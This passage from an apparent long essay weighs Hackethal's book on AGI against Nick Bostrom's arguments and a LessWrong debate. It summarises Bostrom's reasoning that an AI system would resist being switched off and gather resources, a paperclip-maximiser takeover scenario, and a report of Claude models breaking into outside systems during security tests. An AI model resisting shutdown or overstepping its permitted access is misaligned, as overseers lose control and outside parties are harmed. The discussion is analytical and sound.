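Chapter 8 is about the ethics and dangers of intelligence research. Hackethal's main opponent on danger is Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's argument has two main premises. The first is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a system of nearly any ability could have nearly any final goal. In his best-known illustration, which also appears in *The Misfit Prodigy*, someone asks a powerful system to improve the output of a paperclip factory. The system improves itself to do the job better and ends up turning the whole Earth into paperclip factories.

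The second premise is that most goals give a system reason to gather resources and to avoid being stopped. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running and no chance if someone switches it off. It then has the same reason to prevent anyone from switching it off whether its task is making paperclips or curing malaria. Exceptions, such as a system whose only goal is to be switched off, are rare. Bostrom concludes that a system far more capable than people could destroy them without any ill will.

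Much of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is about how to keep a superintelligent system under control or give it good goals. Bostrom thinks the benefits of success would be enormous, and he does not conclude that nobody should build such a system. Hackethal nevertheless calls the book a "nauseatingly pessimistic attempt to snuff out AGI before it is even built", which he attributes to Bostrom being a "slave of static functions".

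In programming, a function is a piece of code that takes an input and returns an output, and a static one would presumably stay the same however often it ran. Applied to a person, the phrase suggests ideas that run without being examined, like the automatic routines to which Hackethal compares animal behaviour. On this reading, he is explaining why Bostrom holds his view, but that explanation doesn't make either premise less likely to be true. The description is also very easy to vary, since Bostrom could call Hackethal a slave of static optimism with just as much support.

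But the phrase does suggest that Hackethal could attack the premise that the paperclip system's goal never changes, however intelligent the system becomes. In the neo-Darwinian theory, a goal would presumably be one of the competing ideas, so a real AGI could criticise the goal of making paperclips and drop it, just as a person can leave a career that no longer seems worthwhile. If so, the first premise is false of AGI in Hackethal's sense, because a mind that creative could not be locked into an arbitrary goal.

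The attack succeeds only in part. It would show that an AGI can change its goals, but Bostrom's conclusion requires only that it might keep a bad one for long enough. People can criticise their own aims, yet some have pursued conquest until they died. The theory also gives no reason to expect that the goals that win the competition will be good. An AGI that revises its own goals might be harder to predict than one whose goal stays fixed.

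*Notes on "Superintelligence" by Nick Bostrom* (2016), by another critical rationalist, makes a different objection to Bostrom. It dismisses his talk of accelerating progress as prophecy, because the future depends on what people will know then, and nobody can have that knowledge now. This is a fair objection to confident dates, but a much weaker one to Bostrom's two premises, which concern what a system would have reason to do if someone built it. An engineer can likewise warn that a bridge will fall under a certain load without predicting that anyone will drive that load across it. The objection also applies to the claim that "deep learning will never lead to AGI", since that too is a claim about future knowledge.

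The same critic complains that Bostrom's proposals would make scientists and AIs slaves of the government. If an AGI is a person, confining it or rewriting its goals raises a serious moral question. But a person can have rights and still be dangerous, and societies restrain humans who threaten others without denying that they are people.

The larger difficulty is that Hackethal and Bostrom are discussing different things. Hackethal means a knowledge creator, which he regards as a person, while Bostrom means anything that greatly outperforms people at almost every intellectual task, however it does so. Bostrom classifies systems by how people use them, calling those that answer questions "oracles" and those that carry out commands "genies". Quillette (2024) counts ChatGPT as an oracle and OpenAI's custom chatbots that can take actions as genies. Neither label depends on whether the software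 chooses its own problems or can criticise its goals.

In 2020 Hackethal could have closed this gap by saying that software without creativity would never be capable enough to matter. That is hard to defend after the results of 2025 and 2026. If the model that refuted the exponential time hypothesis created knowledge, then mainstream research has made progress towards AGI after all. If it did not, then a system can do work that experts had failed to do for decades without being a person, and an argument about how persons revise their goals does not show that such a system is safe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems, which did harm whether or not the models are persons.

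## Who read the book and how they responded

Hackethal thanks four people in the acknowledgements of *A Window on Intelligence*. Three of them, Thatchaphol Saranurak, Bruce Nielson and Ella Hoeppner, read parts of the book before publication, criticised it and suggested improvements. The fourth is Deutsch, who answered his questions over the years and whose books were among his inspirations. He does not suggest that Deutsch read the draft, or that any of the others read all of it. The sentence thanking them later became the subject of a dispute, and Hackethal reprinted it in full in *Elliot Temple misquotes ‘A Window on Intelligence’* (2025).

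Hackethal thanked Hoeppner for her criticism, but she was not satisfied with the result and published her objections to the neo-Darwinian theory of the mind in 2021. The disagreement seems to have been friendly. In the notes to their podcast conversation, Hackethal wrote that perhaps a handful of people were working on AGI with an approach that nobody had refuted, and that she was one of them. This is high praise from a critical rationalist, for whom surviving criticism is the most a theory can do. He also noticed during the conversation that he had changed his mind about how urgently people should pursue whole-brain emulation (copying a brain in software).

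A search found no comment by Deutsch on the finished book. Nielson hosts a podcast about AGI and Popper's theory of knowledge, but the descriptions of 70 of its episodes mention neither Hackethal nor the book.

### What Nielson has disputed since

Nielson was interested in AI before the book came out. In *Interesting Article*, Nielson (2018) told an online discussion group that he had taken up AI because he saw it as "the ultimate example of Popper's theories". Inspired by an essay by Deutsch, he went on to earn a master's degree in the field. His podcast episodes are about Deutsch's ideas and don't reply to Hackethal, but several question premises that Hackethal's book shares.

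One of these premises is that animals are not intelligent. Nielson spent four episodes of *The Theory of Anything* on Richard Byrne, who studies how animals came to think. Byrne found that nearly all animals learn by trial and error. He regards this as a form of evolution that eliminates an animal's failed behaviours instead of the animal itself. Popper said much the same of people and their theories, so if Byrne is right, the advantage Popper saw in criticism is not entirely unique to people. Byrne also credits great apes with "insight", the ability to use mental models. Deutsch reads the same research differently, pointing out that apes show no understanding of what their individual gestures do.

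Nielson thinks the view that animals have feelings prevails because it has no real competitor, not because it is a great theory. He thinks people who try to explain animal behaviour without feelings tend to assume them tacitly or invent a bad explanation for each case. Hackethal's competing theory is that animals run automatic routines uncritically. To meet Nielson's standard, Hackethal would have to say in advance what behaviour such routines could not produce.

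Nielson's example of a walking robot bears on Hackethal's claim that improving a program always takes creativity. An engineer can make a robot walk by genetic programming, in which a computer varies a population of control programs, keeps those that work best, and repeats. Deutsch defines knowledge as adapted information that causes itself to remain so. Nielson points out that the walking program seems to fit this definition, although Deutsch does not count it as knowledge and holds that knowledge has only two known sources, biological evolution and human minds. Nielson suggests a separate theory for the other cases, such as the immune system and animal learning, which he calls "simul-knowledge". The new name would not help Hackethal much, because the robot would still walk better than it did before.

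Nielson has also criticised the hard-to-vary principle, though sympathetically. He asks whether the best theories are hard to vary, and thinks the idea may be closely connected with Popper's objection to *ad hoc* changes, which rescue a theory from a refutation by making it less testable. Nielson uses the term "Popper's ratchet" for the rule that a scientist may repair a theory only by making it more testable. For example, when Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, which they could then look for with telescopes. Exempting Uranus from Newton's laws would also have removed the conflict, but given astronomers nothing new to test.

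Hackethal's definition of a good program could be defended by adding "and remain easy to maintain" to the problem the program must solve. The ratchet gives a better reason to reject this defense. After the addition, a good program with easily replaced parts is no longer a counterexample, and the definition rules out less than before.

Hackethal's claim that AGI research has made no progress has also lost some support in his own circle. In an episode of *The Theory of Anything* released on 27 May 2025, Nielson and Johansen asked whether it makes sense to deny that the work of OpenAI or DeepMind is at least an important stepping stone towards human-level creativity. They also questioned a common argument among critical rationalists, that current AI is the opposite of human intelligence because it obeys and people can disobey. One difficulty with this argument is that a broken calculator does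 not do as it is told either. To be a sign of intelligence, disobedience would have to come from judging an instruction and rejecting it, so the relevant ability is judgement rather than disobedience.

### An interview and a disputed quotation

The book's first public discussion seems to have been an interview with Christofer Lövgren, the host of Do Explain. Hackethal linked to it in his podcast notes of July 2020, so it took place within about a month of publication. According to its description, the episode, *A Window on Intelligence, with Dennis Hackethal*, covers problems with current AI research and possible solutions, the evolution of intelligence, psychotherapy as a software engineering problem, and space travel. The two also discussed open problems in Popper's theory of knowledge.

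The interview is better evidence of what Hackethal thought than of how well his arguments hold up. He recommended it, along with the book, as a place where he had explained the neo-Darwinian theory. Lövgren advertises his show as playful conversations about topics including "good explanations", a phrase central to Deutsch's philosophy. Hackethal was therefore explaining his book to a host who already had some sympathy with its starting point.

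Elliot Temple, another writer on critical rationalism, quoted the acknowledgements in a way that Hackethal objected to in February 2025. Temple's quotation begins partway through the sentence:

| Hackethal's sentence | Temple's quotation |
|---|---|
| "I thank my friends and colleagues", then the names of Saranurak, Nielson and Hoeppner | Left out |
| Their help: reading parts of the book, criticising it and suggesting improvements | Left out |
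| Deutsch, "whose books were some of the inspirations for this book" | The same words |
| "for tirelessly answering my many questions over the years" | The same words |

Hackethal ran both versions through an online tool that compares a quotation with its original. The tool found one fault, an unmarked deletion. He is right that Temple left out words without an ellipsis. Because "David" is capitalized anyway, a reader might not notice at once that the original sentence started earlier, although the missing verb is a clue.

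The omission makes Deutsch look like the only person Hackethal thanked. It also removes the contrast between the three people who read parts of the draft and Deutsch, who answered questions, so a reader could more easily suppose that Deutsch had helped with the manuscript. But the quoted words about Deutsch are accurate, and they describe his help only as answering questions. Many style guides do not require an ellipsis when a quotation starts mid-sentence, and the tool comes with a warning that its results may not match a particular guide. "Misquotes" therefore seems too strong a word for what Temple did in this case.

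A search did not find Temple's own page, so it is unclear what the quotation was meant to support. Leaving out the other three names was a serious omission if Temple was discussing who had checked the book, but they were irrelevant if the subject was how much Hackethal owed to Deutsch. Either way, the quotation has no bearing on whether the book's arguments are right.

### Critical rationalism on LessWrong

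General web searches found no review of the book on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, or on the Effective Altruism Forum. One may still exist, since search engines often miss posts with few readers. The book's Goodreads discussion page listed no topics.

Members of these forums have argued with critical rationalists about AI, though, and one long LessWrong exchange, *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, covers much of the same ground as the book. It is about the school rather than Hackethal, and it predates his book, since the commenters treat DeepMind's AlphaZero as recent news.

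The poster argues that people are universal knowledge creators and that nothing can be partly universal, because making something universal is easier than limiting it. Manufacturers put general-purpose chips in washing machines because limiting a chip to washing would be harder than programming an ordinary one. Likewise, people can apply conjecture and criticism to any problem, and confining these methods to some problems would take extra work. The poster concludes that anything able to create some knowledge can create all of it, so AGI will arrive in one jump. In the poster's view, AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier program for the game of Go, was not a step towards AGI because the programmers supplied the knowledge. The poster also concludes that an AGI would be no more dangerous than an evil human. Hackethal's reply to Bostrom similarly treats AGI as a person.

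The washing-machine comparison is weaker than it looks. General-purpose chips are cheap because engineers already know how to design them, but nobody knows how to design a universal knowledge creator. Before Turing and his successors, single-purpose machines were much easier to build than universal ones, and people built many of them.

The best reply in the comments was about the robot scientists Adam and Eve. As the commenter described them, they generate hypotheses about yeast, design experiments that could falsify as many of these as possible, and run the experiments in an automated laboratory. They rediscovered parts of cell biology, and later versions made new discoveries about genes, but they will never play the piano or run a nail salon. This is a strong counterexample because it uses Popper's own standard. The machines make guesses and try to refute them, but only about a narrow subject.

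The poster answered that something is a universal knowledge creator if it can create knowledge in "some disparate domains". This is a stricter requirement than the post's, which was to create any knowledge at all. With this answer, the poster also concedes the commenter's point, unless Adam and Eve's discoveries were not knowledge or the knowledge was really their programmers'. A supporter of the post had made the second argument about AlphaZero, saying that the decision to use self-play for chess and not for poetry was the programmers' knowledge. This is true, but it does not account for the moves AlphaZero found that its programmers did not know.

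The same supporter asked for results in three "disparate" domains, and someone replied "Chess, Go, Shogi". The supporter then listed architecture, cancer research, poetry and knitting, among others. Another commenter asked how large a domain could be, and whether all of reality might count as one. Without a definition of "disparate", nobody can say which programs would pass the test.

The comments on animals raised a similar difficulty. The poster held that all of a dog's knowledge is in its genes, which contain algorithms that experience can adjust. A commenter brought up orcas that strand themselves on beaches to catch seal pups. Only two pods are known to do this, and there is evidence that adults teach it to their young. A defender of the post answered that genetically programmed algorithms can also store data and read it later, as enemies in video games do. That may be so, but if the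 genes supply only an ability to learn and orcas learn the technique from one another, the technique is not in the genes. Nielson later raised the same problem for Deutsch, who accepts that animals have memes.

The post also argued that faster hardware would give an AGI little advantage, because the brain's computing power does not limit human thinking. One commenter disagreed and proposed a chess match between two copies of the same program, one running on AlphaZero's hardware and the other on a 486, a processor from around 1990. Chess is a special case, since a program can always use more time to search for moves. But universality concerns what a mind can eventually explain, not how long it takes. A mind exactly like a person's but running a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Bad ideas or slow experiments could still hold it up, as the poster would probably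 reply, but it would also have more time to find the bad ideas.

### Evidence, induction and probability

Several commenters complained that the post made assertions with little evidence. The poster replied that they seemed to think evidence comes first, a view the post had argued against. The commenters wanted a reason to think the claims were true, or at least likely. Critical rationalists think there is no such reason for any theory, and want to hear what is wrong with a theory instead. Commenters who offered counterexamples made more progress, since a critical rationalist has to answer those.

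At least once, the poster used the kind of argument that the post rejects. When a commenter doubted that people could eventually build anything that physics allows, the poster pointed to the progress from the African savannah to nuclear reactors and asked why it should not continue. On its face, that is a generalisation from past experience. A critical rationalist could say that the history only illustrates a theory about human minds, but then it does not support the theory, and the commenter's doubt remains unanswered.

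They also meant different things by "induction". For Popper it meant deriving theories from observations, and *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* objects that people need a theory before they can decide what to observe. Its main target is a LessWrong guide to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, which the guide describes as an algorithm that takes in data and outputs the rule behind them. But the method starts with every program that could generate data and discards those whose output conflicts with the observations. This is fairly close to guessing and eliminating errors, except that no real computer could go through all the guesses. The remaining disagreement is about the programs that survive. Solomonoff induction gives shorter ones more weight, so that a program ten bits shorter than another counts 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much, whereas critical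 rationalists reject such weights.

According to the post, probabilities belong to events and not to ideas, and a false idea has no objective probability of being true. Most Bayesians, who use probabilities to express how confident someone should be, could agree with the second statement. If a coin under someone's hand has landed heads, there is no objective chance that it landed tails, but a person who has not looked can reasonably give tails a 50% probability.

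The post's better argument is that nobody knows how an idea will be refuted in future. Suppose theory A predicts an experimental result with certainty, and theory B gives it a 50% chance. Someone gives A and B 40% each, reserves 20% for theories nobody has thought of, and then sees the result. If the unknown theories all ruled it out, A's probability should rise to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 67%. If they all predicted it, A's probability should rise only to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 50%. Nobody can know which figure is right, and the 20% was itself a guess.

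A Bayesian can answer that A is now twice as probable as B in both cases, so the known theories can be compared despite the unknown ones. A critical rationalist would probably prefer A too, because it was at greater risk of being refuted. The two differ more when someone has to act before the question is settled. In the dispute over Hackethal's "awfully big bet" on animals, for example, a Bayesian would weigh a probability that Hackethal does not assign.
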